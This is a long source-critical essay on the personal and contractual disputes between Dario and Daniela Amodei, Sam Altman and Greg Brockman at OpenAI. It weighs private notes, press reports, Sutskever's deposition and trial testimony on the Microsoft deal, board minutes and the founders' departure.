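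Farrow's impression of Altman suggests something between a lie and an honest mistake. He told Remnick that he didn't think of Altman as a villain, and that Altman dislikes conflict and often believes what he is saying in the moment. He also said that Altman tends to work out what the other person wants and say that he wants it too. Someone like that might assure Amodei that OpenAI would remain free to merge, assure Microsoft that it would have the final word, and put off noticing the contradiction. The two reporters described a similar complaint from 2026, when Microsoft executives accused Altman of announcing an agreement with Amazon that conflicted with Microsoft's exclusive rights. That complaint makes the 2019 story easier to believe, but Altman could have been careless with the Amazon agreement and still honest about the Microsoft deal in 2019.

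In his reply to the reporters, Altman neither denied that the conversation happened nor said that Amodei had misunderstood him. But it had taken place almost seven years earlier, and it was probably far more memorable for Amodei than for him.

The events that followed don't depend on anyone's memory. Whatever Altman had believed before, he knew about the provision once a colleague had confirmed it to him. The deal went ahead, and Microsoft kept its approval rights. Amodei had lost on his top demand, even though Altman had agreed to it and Amodei had caught the problem before the deal closed. He still stayed for another year and a half and accepted a promotion to vice president of research, so he evidently thought he could achieve something at OpenAI.

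### Hao's version of the deal

Karen Hao reports that the safety group was surprised to learn, after OpenAI had signed the deal, how much technology Altman had promised Microsoft. Her account concerns Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models, whereas Farrow and Marantz write about mergers and place Amodei's discovery before the deal closed.

Both could be true, because the two sets of rights seem to have been in separate contracts. According to GeekWire's records, the approval rights were in the partnership agreement. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unsigned dossier that cites the court's filings, places Microsoft's rights to commercialise the technology in a "Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement". Amodei could therefore have searched the partnership agreement in June for threats to merge-and-assist without seeing the licence terms.

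The dates also fit. Ithildin lists the investment under 2 July 2019, and the companies announced it on 22 July. Any discovery after signing would therefore have come after the quarrel over mergers, though perhaps only by days. Once the announcement had mentioned the licence, the group must have been surprised by how much it covered rather than by its existence.

One difficulty is that Amodei, after finding the merger provision, had good reason to distrust Altman's description of the rest of the deal and to ask for the other contract. Perhaps nobody showed it to him. Hao's sources may also have been other members of the group, who knew less about the negotiations than he did. Someone who had only heard about the June quarrel could even have later remembered it as a quarrel about technology, in which case the two versions describe the same event. The part of the story about the merger provision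 is more certain because a company document supports it.

The access Altman promised Microsoft had a limit. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that OpenAI could end this access if its board decided that the technology had reached AGI. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this provision in 2019. It was a real concession to OpenAI's mission, because it kept the most dangerous technology under the nonprofit's control.

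However, it would not have addressed either of the group's complaints. The licence covered everything short of AGI, including language models that the group considered too risky to release. The merge-and-assist clause applied when another laboratory was about to build AGI before OpenAI did. At that point the board would have had no grounds for ending Microsoft's access, and Microsoft would still have had its veto.

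To Vima's copy of Hagey and Jin's article, published weeks before Farrow and Marantz's, doesn't mention the Microsoft deal. Anyone relying on it alone would not know that Amodei and Altman had fought over a contract with large consequences for OpenAI's mission. Hagey and Jin trace the split to quarrels about power and credit as well as safety. Someone who read only Farrow and Marantz's passage on the deal could easily miss how much of the hostility was personal.

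### How Karnofsky voted

The creation of the capped-profit company led to another dispute about the written record. Holden Karnofsky, a director and Daniela Amodei's husband, objected that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit. "I can't do that in good faith," he said. He voted against it, according to notes from the time that Farrow and Marantz cite. A lawyer for the board then warned that a dissenting vote "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the new structure was legitimate. The minutes list his vote as an abstention, a change to which he had apparently not consented, the reporters write.

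OpenAI stands by the minutes. It gave the reporters a copy and told them that several employees remember Karnofsky abstaining.

Karnofsky's objection had a sound basis, because the higher the cap on investors' returns, the less the nonprofit's share was worth. In July 2019 Amy Hood wrote to colleagues that the cap on Microsoft's returns was "larger than 90% of public companies", and she doubted that it was "terribly constraining" or "terribly altruistic". Ithildin gives the target return on Microsoft's $1 billion as $20 billion. Hood, an experienced financial officer on the investor's side, also thought that the nonprofit had given a great deal away, though she was not discussing Karnofsky's vote. Altman could answer that without investors there might never have been profits to share.

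How Karnofsky voted is harder to decide. Minutes usually carry more authority than private notes because directors can read them and ask for corrections, but these minutes can't settle the matter, since the accusation is that someone deliberately changed the vote in them. Karnofsky's remark about good faith can't settle it either, because a director who felt unable to support a plan might vote against it or abstain. The lawyer's reported warning would have been a motive for changing the record. The accounts of OpenAI's witnesses count against the accusation, but the witnesses are unnamed, and some may still work for the company.

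Farrow and Marantz don't attribute the notes to Amodei. If he wrote them, he may have been recording what his brother-in-law had told him, since he was not a director himself. That would make them second-hand testimony about the meeting, which deserves much less weight than a director's own notes.

Farrow and Marantz call the change "a potential falsification of business records". thezvi goes further, discussing the episode under a heading that calls it securities fraud. That label goes beyond the evidence, since it isn't clear that any investor relied on the recorded vote or lost money because of it. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) also discussed possible fraud as one of three main topics from the article, and ended by asking whether any of its legal issues could stop or correct OpenAI's course.

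In both versions, Karnofsky, the Amodeis' closest ally on the board, did not vote for the new structure. The board adopted it anyway, and his objection did not delay it.

### The memo of late 2020

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo on "market" and "public-good" companies. By then he had stopped trying to fix the laboratory's commitments and was describing a different kind of company. Colleagues knew him for long technical memos, and Hagey and Jin describe this one as a theory of how an AI company should be organised. He counted OpenAI among the market companies, which expected eventually to sell AGI itself, and recommended a mix of 75% public good and 25% market.

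The memo helps explain why he cared so much about the merger veto. A company that plans to sell AGI has no reason to help a rival build it first, because it would be giving up its main product. A public-good company can more easily keep a promise to help, at least in principle, because its purpose is a safe outcome, whoever achieves it. Amodei seems to have concluded that the problem went beyond a single contract provision.

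Hagey and Jin do not say whether the percentages in his ratio refer to staff, money or something else. Even a company that was only one-quarter commercial would have needed enormous sums for computing power, and its investors would probably have asked for approval rights like Microsoft's. A different mix of work would not have protected a merge-and-assist promise unless the founders had also negotiated better terms.

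The memo also differs from the notes in its diagnosis. Amodei wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", but in the memo the problem was that OpenAI had become a market company. A new chief executive might have solved the first problem but would have done much less about the second, because he would have had the same investor and the same need for money. Amodei could have believed both diagnoses, especially if he held Altman responsible for the commercial strategy. He may also have preferred to keep the personal judgement private and put the structural one in a memo for colleagues.

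### How much private notes can prove

Notes made at the time are valuable mainly because their author doesn't yet know what will happen later. In 2019 Amodei had no rival company to promote, so if he wrote that year that merge-and-assist was his first demand, he can't have invented the concern later to make Anthropic look principled. The notes are therefore good evidence of what he cared about and how he felt. They can also establish dates and preserve exact words that people would otherwise forget.

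Some of the material may be later recollection. Farrow and Marantz introduce the line about the Charter with "Amodei recalled", so he may have said it to someone years later. They also mention an early note in which Amodei recalled asking Brockman about his priorities and Brockman answering that he wanted "money and power". Brockman disputes this. His diary contains the entry "Financially what will take me to $1B", but also one in which he was happy not to become rich as long as nobody else did. The diary confirms that he was thinking about money, but not that he gave Amodei that answer, and it shows him as more divided than the note does.

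Amodei could record what Altman said, but he did not directly know what Altman intended. Sutskever later came to a similar view of Altman's honesty, although he and Amodei were never close friends. Because these two senior colleagues were not allies, their agreement is evidence about Altman's general conduct, but it does not add to what is known about the conversation in June 2019.

The notes are also incomplete in a way that favours Amodei. The 200 pages average about four a month over his four and a half years at OpenAI. People are more likely to write down a broken promise than a kept one, and Farrow and Marantz then selected from these pages for an article about whether Altman could be trusted. Even thezvi, a harsh critic of Altman, thought that the article, though mostly fair, belonged to a style of journalism that makes things look suspicious. The full notes might include occasions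 when Altman gave way or Amodei behaved badly.

A court would not accept the article as proof. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected news stories that Musk's AI company had offered as evidence on another point, calling newspaper articles "classic hearsay". Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that it is true. The judge would have preferred sworn declarations from the investors concerned. The best witness to the quarrel over the merger provision would be the unnamed colleague who had to tell Altman that the provision was there.

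## Interview-based reporting: who had authority over whom

The struggle over who would run OpenAI began in early 2018, more than a year before Altman and Dario Amodei clashed over Microsoft's rights. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin's investigation for the Wall Street Journal is the fullest account. They write mostly about who led which project, who answered to whom and who got the credit, and little about contracts.

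The Dow Jones wire carried the article, *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, on 27 March 2026 under Hagey's name alone, with both reporters' addresses at the end. According to the copy in To Vima, the two reporters interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. Many of the details were new.

The people interviewed had a stake in how the split was explained. In March 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, each valued at more than $300 billion, were both preparing to go public and had just fought over a Pentagon contract. Dario had called OpenAI "mendacious" in a post to his staff, and Anthropic's internal brand strategy was to be the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. People at Anthropic had a reason to attribute the split to principle, and people at OpenAI had a reason to attribute it to ego. Interviewing both sides helps, but readers can't tell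 which side supplied which story.

The article also includes no replies from Altman, Brockman or the Amodeis about the individual episodes, whereas Farrow and Marantz printed Altman's and Brockman's objections next to the claims. Some passages describe private feelings, such as a researcher's embarrassment at a staff meeting. These descriptions must have come from the person concerned, someone they confided in, or a witness who was guessing.

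### Two promises in 2018

Dario and Brockman had once been close colleagues. Brockman tried to recruit him for the founding team in 2015, and after Dario joined in 2016 the two stayed up late training AI agents to play video games. One of the lab's early projects, Universe, aimed to train agents to play games and use computers as people do, but by 2017 it was floundering. After the layoffs and Brockman's idea of selling AGI to governments, Dario no longer wanted him in charge.

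When Musk left in early 2018, Dario told Altman that he would stay only if Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge, and Altman agreed. Soon afterwards, at a meeting about the company's reporting structure, Brockman mentioned another promise. According to Hagey and Jin, Altman had assured Brockman and Sutskever that they could "fire" him if they came to believe he was running the lab badly. Dario felt that this conflicted with Altman's promise to him.

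Farrow and Marantz describe the resignation pact differently in the passage that thezvi quotes. They call it a "secret handshake deal" in which Altman got the title of chief executive and agreed in exchange to resign if Brockman and Sutskever "deemed it necessary". Altman disputed this, saying that he took the job only because others asked him to. Brockman told the reporters that Altman had informally promised to step down if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. He said that Altman made the promise "unilaterally", over their objections, and called it "purely altruistic".

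All three men confirmed that the pact existed, which makes it one of the best-supported facts in the story. The accounts differ on whether Altman got anything for it. According to the New Yorker, he made the promise in exchange for the top job, while Brockman says he got nothing in return. Brockman had an interest in his own version, since the New Yorker's makes him a party to a secret bargain over who would lead a nonprofit. But he had also brought up the promise himself at a meeting where Dario could hear about it, which suggests he wasn't trying to keep it secret.

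The Journal's word "fire" is misleading if taken literally, because only the board could dismiss a chief executive. But a resignation needs no vote, so if Altman kept his promise to resign, Brockman and Sutskever, who by March 2019 held two of the board's eight seats, could remove him without persuading any other director. The board was alarmed when it later learned of the arrangement, and Farrow and Marantz write that Altman had in effect appointed "his own shadow board".

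The pact probably meant little in practice, because nothing enforced it except Altman's word. It also required Brockman and Sutskever to agree. By 2023 Sutskever had compiled seventy pages of Slack messages to show that neither Altman nor Brockman should be running OpenAI. He was unlikely to get Brockman's help in asking Altman to leave, and he took his case to the board.

Whether Altman broke his promise to Dario depends on what "in charge" meant. Neither Brockman nor Sutskever took over the lab, so in the narrow sense he kept it. But Dario had wanted to be free of their authority, and a chief executive who has agreed to leave if two colleagues ask will hesitate to overrule them. Altman had also just agreed with Dario that the staff had no faith in the two as leaders. The most charitable explanation is that he was reassuring two founders he was about to move aside.

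Hagey and Jin don't say which promise came first. If it was the pact, Altman hid something important from Dario when he persuaded him to stay. If it was the promise to Dario, Altman undercut it within weeks or months. Altman looks bad either way, but he got what he needed, since he had the leadership and all three men stayed. Dario also asked for a lot. He made two co-founders' loss of authority a condition of his staying, and he got Altman to agree.

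Retellings have garbled the episode. Harvey (2026), in *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, writes that Dario discovered a deal that gave both men "the power to fire him", which most naturally means the power to fire Dario. In the Journal's account, the deal put Altman's job at risk. The difference matters because a secret power to fire Dario would have broken Altman's promise outright.

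### Keeping Brockman off the language project

Brockman recruited Daniela Amodei to OpenAI, where she worked on engineering management and recruiting before leading the language project with Alec Radford. After Radford's early GPT work showed promise, Brockman wanted a role in it.

Brockman liked to write code himself. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), he said that he had kept coding for almost a decade after becoming a chief technology officer, first at Stripe. He found it hard to give up coding, so he would naturally want to work on the most exciting research at OpenAI.

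Dario, then research director, wanted Brockman "nowhere near" the project. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Dario to let him in. Daniela told Brockman that he couldn't work on it. Altman then asked her whether there was any way to make it work, and she offered to step down as the project's head rather than accept Brockman. Altman asked her to stay and said he would find another way.

At a staff meeting after that, Dario listed many reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. According to Hagey and Jin, Radford was mortified because he felt that senior executives were using his preferences in a proxy war. Brockman and Altman reluctantly gave in.

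The article doesn't date the dispute, but it falls between Daniela's arrival in 2018 and late 2019, when Dario stopped being research director. In that period Brockman was chief technology officer and, by March 2019 at the latest, chairman of the board. He also had the chief executive's support. Dario, as research director, and Daniela, as co-leader of one project, still kept him off the work he most wanted to do, so they were not marginalized at that point.

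The Amodeis won because OpenAI needed them more than it needed Brockman on that project. Daniela's offer to step down worked as a threat, whether or not she intended it, because Altman would have lost a project leader to please a colleague. Altman asked and lobbied, but he never ordered her to accept Brockman. He promised to find another solution but didn't find one.

Dario comes out of the episode worst. He may have been telling the truth about Radford preferring not to work with Brockman. But Radford had laid the groundwork for the whole line of research, and his reaction suggests that he hadn't agreed to have his feelings about a co-founder announced to the staff. Brockman can't have enjoyed it either. As research director, Dario had good reasons to keep a harmonious team together, but he could have explained them to Altman in private.

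Brockman's conduct was more ordinary. He went over the project leaders' heads, as executives often do, and accepted the result when it went against him. Because Altman did not impose him on the team, the story shows the Amodeis refusing to share the project, not two co-founders overriding the people who ran the research.

### Slides, a podcast and the promotion

Dario complained that Altman underplayed his role. He was also annoyed that Brockman discussed the Charter, among other subjects, on a podcast, when Brockman had contributed less to it than Dario had. Dario's private notes give this complaint some support, since they show him arguing for the merge-and-assist clause.

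In 2018 Brockman asked Dario to double-check a fact on a slide for an important meeting. Dario asked who the slides were for, and Brockman said that he and Altman were going to see former president Barack Obama. Dario was angry that they had left him out. The article doesn't say whether they then invited him.

Altman and Brockman look careless in this incident, and Dario looks thin-skinned. Dario had argued in 2016 that the government should be the first to hear how fast AI was moving, while Brockman wanted to tell the whole country. Now Brockman was going to explain the subject to Obama, with Dario as his fact-checker. Dario could have resented that for reasons other than vanity if he cared how powerful people understood AI. But Obama had left office by then, and Hagey and Jin present the incident as a slight.

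In 2019 Dario asked to become vice president of research, and Altman agreed. Altman set out the terms in an email to the board that November. Dario would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Altman wrote, Dario would not "denigrate" any project that he didn't believe in but colleagues wanted to "bet" on.

The direct reporting line meant that neither Brockman nor Sutskever would stand between Dario and Altman. Altman was in effect renewing his 2018 promise, now in writing and with the directors as witnesses. The clause on publicity addressed Dario's complaints about credit. Chief executives rarely have to promise a board that three of their subordinates will get equal press attention, and Altman's promise shows how badly these men were getting on.

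The promise not to denigrate projects implies that Dario had been doing so, or at least that Altman thought he had. The word "bet" suggests that the promise was about research. OpenAI had no commercial product in November 2019, and many of its researchers doubted Dario's own plan for GPT-3. He could have been harsh about their projects while defending his. Under the quoted wording, he could still object to a project as dangerous, although a colleague might not have distinguished that from denigration.

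This email was written at the time, so it is stronger evidence than the anonymous recollections around it. It is still Altman's description of what Dario had agreed to, and Hagey and Jin quote only one phrase from it. But Altman is unlikely to have misstated the terms, because one of the directors, Karnofsky, could have checked them with Dario, his brother-in-law.

The terms clearly favored Dario. He got the title, the reporting line and the publicity in return for a promise to be polite. But five months earlier he had lost his most important safety demand, over Microsoft's veto on mergers, and none of the reported terms concerned safety, releases or the Charter. Hagey and Jin don't mention him asking for any such commitment. This is the best evidence in their article that he wanted status for its own sake.

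As a vice president with direct access to Altman, Dario Amodei could influence which models the lab trained and how, so he could argue that rank was a means to that end. But his access still depended on Altman, whose word he already had reason to doubt. By the end of 2020, he would accept only reporting directly to the board.

### The peer reviews of March 2020

The truce lasted a few months. Early in 2020 Altman accused the siblings of plotting against him, and by March relations among the executives were so tense that he asked them to write reviews of one another.

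Brockman wrote a long review of Daniela, in which he accused her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. He showed it to Altman before delivering it, and Altman called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point in a long response, and the fight grew so heated that Brockman at one point offered to withdraw the review.

Nobody clearly won. Brockman may have made the offer because the rebuttal persuaded him, or only because he was tired of fighting. Hagey and Jin don't report whether Daniela accepted it, and they quote neither document.

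Altman handled the reviews badly. He had presumably asked for them to calm his executives down, but he then approved a harsh attack on Daniela before she could answer it. After that, she had little reason to regard him as neutral. In his defence, a chief executive is entitled to say when he thinks a criticism is fair. He had also watched Daniela keep Brockman off the language project and may have believed the complaint was true.

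Whether Brockman's claim was true depends on which processes he meant, and the article doesn't name any. Daniela had managed engineers and hiring, and she became vice president of safety and policy. People waiting to release a model may see a mandatory review as bureaucracy even if the person who required it considers it prudent. If Brockman meant rules of that kind, the quarrel was partly about safety, but if he meant procedures for hiring or assigning people to projects, it was mostly about control. It would help to know whether Daniela applied the same procedures to work her own side favoured, such as the training of GPT-3.

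In an interview with Stratechery, Brockman blamed the 2023 crisis, when the board dismissed Altman, on interpersonal tensions that the leaders hadn't dealt with early enough. Things get much rougher, he said, "if we don't have the hard conversation". The executives had a hard conversation in March 2020, at length and in writing, but it seems only to have made them angrier.

### Ambition, or caution about who was in the room

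Hagey and Jin accept that the Amodeis left over safety but add that fights over "power and credit" also caused personal wounds. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* takes this further. It acknowledges plenty of evidence for the safety explanation but concludes that the break "ran deeper than ideology", pointing to slights, power struggles and Dario's constant feeling of being overlooked, especially in his relationship with Brockman.

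This view has considerable merit. Quarrels over job titles, invitations and performance reviews also happen at companies whose products pose little danger. Brockman told Stratechery that daily life at OpenAI is much like life anywhere else, with people upset because a colleague "didn't include them in the meeting". He was speaking generally, but the remark fits the Obama episode. Hagey and Jin describe no dispute from 2018 to March 2020 in which Dario objects to a particular experiment or release as unsafe.

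Brockman told Stratechery that before OpenAI existed, he had spent a lot of time thinking about AI safety and had run a weekly reading group on it at Stripe. Through Karnofsky he had become interested in effective altruism, one of the first movements to take the dangers of AI seriously. He and the Amodeis started out with many of the same worries, so their falling-out is harder to explain by ideology alone.

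But the article favours the personal explanation by leaving out the Microsoft contract and the sale of access to GPT-3, policy matters on which the two sides disagreed.

Harvey errs in the opposite direction by reducing the split to a contrast between Dario, who thought AI could be scaled fast and safely, and Altman, who put speed and "market dominance" first. Hagey and Jin do not say that Altman ranked them first, and Dario was at least as keen as Altman to build models quickly.

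The best argument for a safety motive concerns the language project. Dario's plan to build models quickly and release them slowly depended on the people who carried it out, because they would know how a model worked and what it could do, and would have a strong say in any decision to release it. Brockman had favoured openness with the public and had proposed selling AGI to governments, so Dario would have seen him as one of the last people to admit to the project.

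Goldman (2026) argued that control over AI can itself be a safety issue. She saw the Pentagon dispute as a sign of how few people hold power over the technology's future. Her argument applies to the Amodeis as much as to Altman, since they too wanted a small group to control the most important project. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao similarly criticizes both the people who fear AI and those who want to rush ahead with it. She writes that each camp claimed the moral authority to keep the technology's development under its own control.

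A wish for control therefore fits both explanations, and Dario's motives probably varied between episodes. He had a serious safety reason to keep Brockman away from the language models, but getting as much publicity as the co-founders would not have made any model safer.

Even on the language project, the evidence for a safety motive is indirect. The only reason Hagey and Jin report from the staff meeting is Radford's preference, which concerns working relationships. Dario gave many other reasons, which may have included the risk of an early release. If so, keeping Brockman off the research team was a weak safeguard, because it affected who built the models, but other people decided when to sell them. Brockman was also still chief technology officer and a director, and he and Sutskever could ask Altman to leave as long as the resignation pact held.

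## Sworn testimony and on-the-record statements by the participants

On 1 October 2025, Ilya Sutskever answered questions under oath about Dario Amodei's demands at OpenAI. Lawyers questioned him on video in San Francisco as part of Musk's lawsuit, which was still months from trial. The published transcript has large gaps (for example, it jumps from page 169 of the original to page 300), and the exchange about the Amodeis takes up little more than a page near the end.

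Many of the questions concern a 52-page memo about Altman that Sutskever sent in 2023 to three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman, whom he accused on the first page of lying, undermining his executives and "pitting his execs against one another". Two of his examples, labelled "Daniela versus Mira" and "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", come from the Amodeis' time at OpenAI.

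### What Sutskever saw and what he heard from others

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, read out the example about Dario. Sutskever had written that Altman took no firm position on Dario's wish to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Eddy asked why he blamed Altman for something Dario was trying to do. Sutskever replied that, as he recalled, he was faulting Altman "for not accepting or rejecting Dario's conditions". His overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. He said he did not know precisely what the conditions were.

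Sutskever was a party to this quarrel, as he acknowledged in his own label for it. He and Dario had set the direction of research together, and Sutskever would have lost his share if Dario had taken over all of it. His opinion that the demand was unfair is therefore that of a rival for the same authority. He is a better witness to Altman's indecision, because he would have been waiting for Altman's answer.

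The transcript gives no date for the demand. It could be Dario's early 2018 condition that neither Brockman nor Sutskever be in charge. Altman accepted that condition, and Dario thought the matter was decided, but Sutskever might not have thought so because of the resignation pact. The demand could also date from late 2020, when Dario would accept only a direct line to the board. Hagey and Jin don't report that Dario asked for Brockman's dismissal on either occasion. Sutskever may have known of a harsher demand that their sources didn't know about, or he may have remembered the demand as harsher than it was.

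Whatever the date of the demand, Altman's failure to refuse it suggests that he was afraid of losing Dario, since a chief executive can easily refuse such a demand from someone he doesn't need. Altman's reported dislike of conflict would also explain it. The testimony also shows how little support Dario had among OpenAI's other leaders. Sutskever thought Altman should have turned Dario down, even though he had backed Dario's plan for GPT-3 and would later try to remove Altman for dishonesty.

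Sutskever gave much less evidence about Daniela. Eddy asked who had told him that Altman set Daniela and Mira Murati against each other, and he answered "Mira". He didn't describe the incident. Nothing in the transcript connects it to the launch of OpenAI's paid interface, although the two women could easily have disagreed about releasing GPT-3. Daniela was vice president of safety and policy, and OpenAI later praised Murati's leadership during the launch.

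Murati made the general complaint herself under oath, in recorded testimony played to the court in Oakland in May 2026. She said Altman had pitted executives against one another and undermined her as technology chief. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She had still wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023, so she was not simply hostile to him. The article doesn't mention Daniela, and Murati's complaint is too general to show what happened between Daniela and Altman.

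Sutskever also said that most of the screenshots in his memo, perhaps all of them, came from Murati. He had repeated her stories about Altman's earlier job at Y Combinator and Brockman's at Stripe without checking them with the people involved, because it "didn't occur" to him. When Eddy then asked about his claim that Altman had misled Murati over the safety review of a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, Sutskever said he now realised he had only thought he knew Altman's position on the review. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", though he still considered second-hand knowledge useful as "an invitation for further investigation". By that standard, his line about Daniela is a good reason to ask her and Murati about it, but weak evidence against Altman.

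Sutskever did describe one episode from his own experience. He testified that Altman had told him and a colleague named Jakub conflicting things about how the company would be run. This resembles the two promises of 2018.

He still owned a stake in OpenAI that had gained value since he left in 2024, and he assumed that OpenAI was paying his lawyers. He therefore had something to lose by damaging Altman, which makes his criticism of Altman more credible, but he risked nothing by criticizing Dario. Eddy also had a reason to bring up the Amodeis, since her questions made Dario look power-hungry and the memo look like gossip.

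Asked about Anthropic's part in the crisis of November 2023, Sutskever said that on the weekend after Altman's dismissal, the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other. He was on the call with Dario and Daniela, and recalled that Anthropic's leaders expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles. He said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended almost at once.

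The Information pointed out that the deal could have put Dario in charge of OpenAI. Three years after he left, he was evidently still interested in running it. This makes it harder to believe he only ever wanted to be left alone to try his own approach. But it doesn't show that he wanted power for its own sake, since the obstacles that ended the talks came from his side.

### What the trial added

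Very little of the trial concerned the Amodeis. KTVU's *Live updates*, a daily log of the three weeks in court in April and May 2026, records no testimony about their conflict with Altman in 2019 and 2020. Musk was suing over the use of his donations, and he testified that he did not think Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 had breached OpenAI's charitable trust. His lawyers therefore had little need to prove what Altman had told Dario about the terms of that investment.

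Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified about a clash with Musk in February 2018. Musk told the staff that he was leaving to build AGI elsewhere, Achiam objected in front of everyone that racing towards it was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. At the next meeting, Achiam said, Dario gave him a golden trophy shaped like a jackass and inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". OpenAI's lawyers wanted the story because it made Musk look reckless. Achiam works for OpenAI and owns a stake in it worth more than $50 million, so he had no reason to flatter the head of Anthropic. His testimony is good evidence that Dario spoke up for safety among colleagues well before he had a company to promote, although in this case he was opposing someone who was already leaving.

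During Altman's testimony, Microsoft's lawyer asked him what rights Microsoft would have to AGI if OpenAI chose not to sell it. Altman answered that Microsoft could commercialise only what OpenAI itself commercialised, and wouldn't get research that OpenAI held back for safety reasons. A rule like this in 2019 would have eased the safety group's fears about the licence. But the question was about Microsoft's rights at the time of the testimony, after years of renegotiation, so Altman's answer doesn't establish what the first contract allowed. It also has no bearing on the veto over mergers.

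Otherwise, the lawyers fought over Altman's honesty in general. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Sutskever confirmed his memo in court and that Toner blamed "a pattern of behavior" for Altman's 2023 dismissal. Altman disagreed with these descriptions. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people he did business with, he said, "I do not think so". The lawyer asked whether those people would agree, and Altman said he couldn't answer for them.

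On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations had run out. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. No court has therefore ruled on what happened between Altman and the Amodeis, and neither the verdict nor the unflattering testimony settles whether Altman deceived Dario.

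### The announcement of December 2020

OpenAI published the only joint statement from the time of the split on 29 December 2020. It contains no hint of a quarrel. According to the company, Dario had "always shared our goal of responsible AI" and was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues for a project that would probably do more research and less product development. The statement doesn't name Daniela, although she was a vice president and had led the exit negotiations.

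The announcement is nearly useless as evidence of how the two sides felt, because they had just negotiated what they could say about each other in public.

The announcement is more useful on policy. Its distinction between research and products matches the one in Dario's memo between public-good and market companies. Murati, whose new role combined research, products and partnerships, described a plan almost opposite to his. OpenAI would put its models into products that people already used, create new ones, and so "gain experience with safe deployment". Dario had wanted safety to come before release, whereas Murati expected to learn how to make models safe partly by selling them. There is a case for her approach, because some misuse appears only once the public has access. But his group had lost the argument by the time it left, since she announced her plan on the day OpenAI made Dario's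 departure public, and the company said that the changes would bring research, product and safety closer together.

### How Dario and Daniela Amodei explain their departure

Dario's public explanations have been broadly consistent but have become more pointed. In a July 2023 interview that Fortune (2023) published that September, he said that a group at OpenAI had developed a very strong belief in two things after working on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He didn't begin with Altman or Microsoft.

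Dario Amodei gave his fullest account in November 2024, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked why he had left OpenAI. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he started with scaling and the importance of pursuing safety alongside it. He thought OpenAI was coming round to scaling, and he said safety had always been part of its "messaging". He then rejected two common explanations for his group's departure. He said it was "false" that they had left because they disliked the Microsoft deal, although there had been a lot of discussion about exactly how to do the deal. He also said they had not left over commercialisation, since they had built GPT-3, the model that OpenAI sold, and he had been involved in selling it.

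Dario Amodei told Lex Fridman that what mattered was how a company builds very powerful AI. He wanted it done in a way that was "cautious, straightforward, honest" and that built trust in the organisation and in individuals. He said safety should be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He refused to discuss anyone else's vision, but he said you might think the other people were dishonest, and you might or might not be right. He thought that arguing with your boss achieves little, but that if you leave and do better, competitors will copy you, which he called a "race to the top".

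He repeated much of this to the investor Nikhil Kamath in February 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI* reports that he had found OpenAI's leaders increasingly willing to believe in scaling but was not convinced that they were serious about doing AI "the right way". If he is right, his group was winning the argument about scaling but not the one about conduct when it left, which fits the history of GPT-3.

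In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that trust was part of the reason. Mint reports that he also said in the interview that "trustworthy actors" in the industry should band together so that the untrustworthy ones have to adopt their standards. He didn't name Altman, but said long experience had taught him that some people "don't do the right thing on their own".

Daniela's version is gentler. At Stanford's business school in 2026, a student asked her why she and Dario had left OpenAI. According to the transcript published by McDowell (2026), she said the founders were "running towards something, versus running away from something". They wanted a company that put safety and responsibility first, and it felt easier to create one outside OpenAI. She said people ask her this fairly often, so her answer was probably practised. She did not mention Altman, Brockman's review of her or any conflict with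 Murati.

Daniela Amodei confirmed that seven people left at first and that others followed soon after. She and Dario had managed all five of the other founders at OpenAI, and she thought most of them had reported to both siblings. So the founders were already a working team with its own managers, and its members knew how to give one another feedback. The people the siblings managed had stayed loyal to them, even if the two had lost control of what OpenAI released.

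Her account also supports Dario on commerce. She said the founders expected from the beginning to run "a commercial entity", and they became a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against a wider mission. She was speaking more than five years later, when Anthropic was already a huge business and a different recollection would have been awkward.

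### Whether the explanation fits the private notes

Dario's denial that he left because of the Microsoft deal is compatible with his notes on the merge-and-assist clause, although the two seem to conflict. He had given Altman a list of conditions for the deal, which makes sense only if he was willing to accept it once Altman met them. He needed Microsoft's chips for GPT-3, and he stayed at OpenAI for eighteen months after the contract was signed. He was angry about the merger veto and about what Altman had told him, and in 2024 he cited honesty and trust to explain his departure, so the deal could have destroyed his trust in Altman without itself being the reason he left.

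But he understated the quarrel badly. Nobody who heard him describe "a lot of discussion" would have guessed at the confrontation of June 2019.

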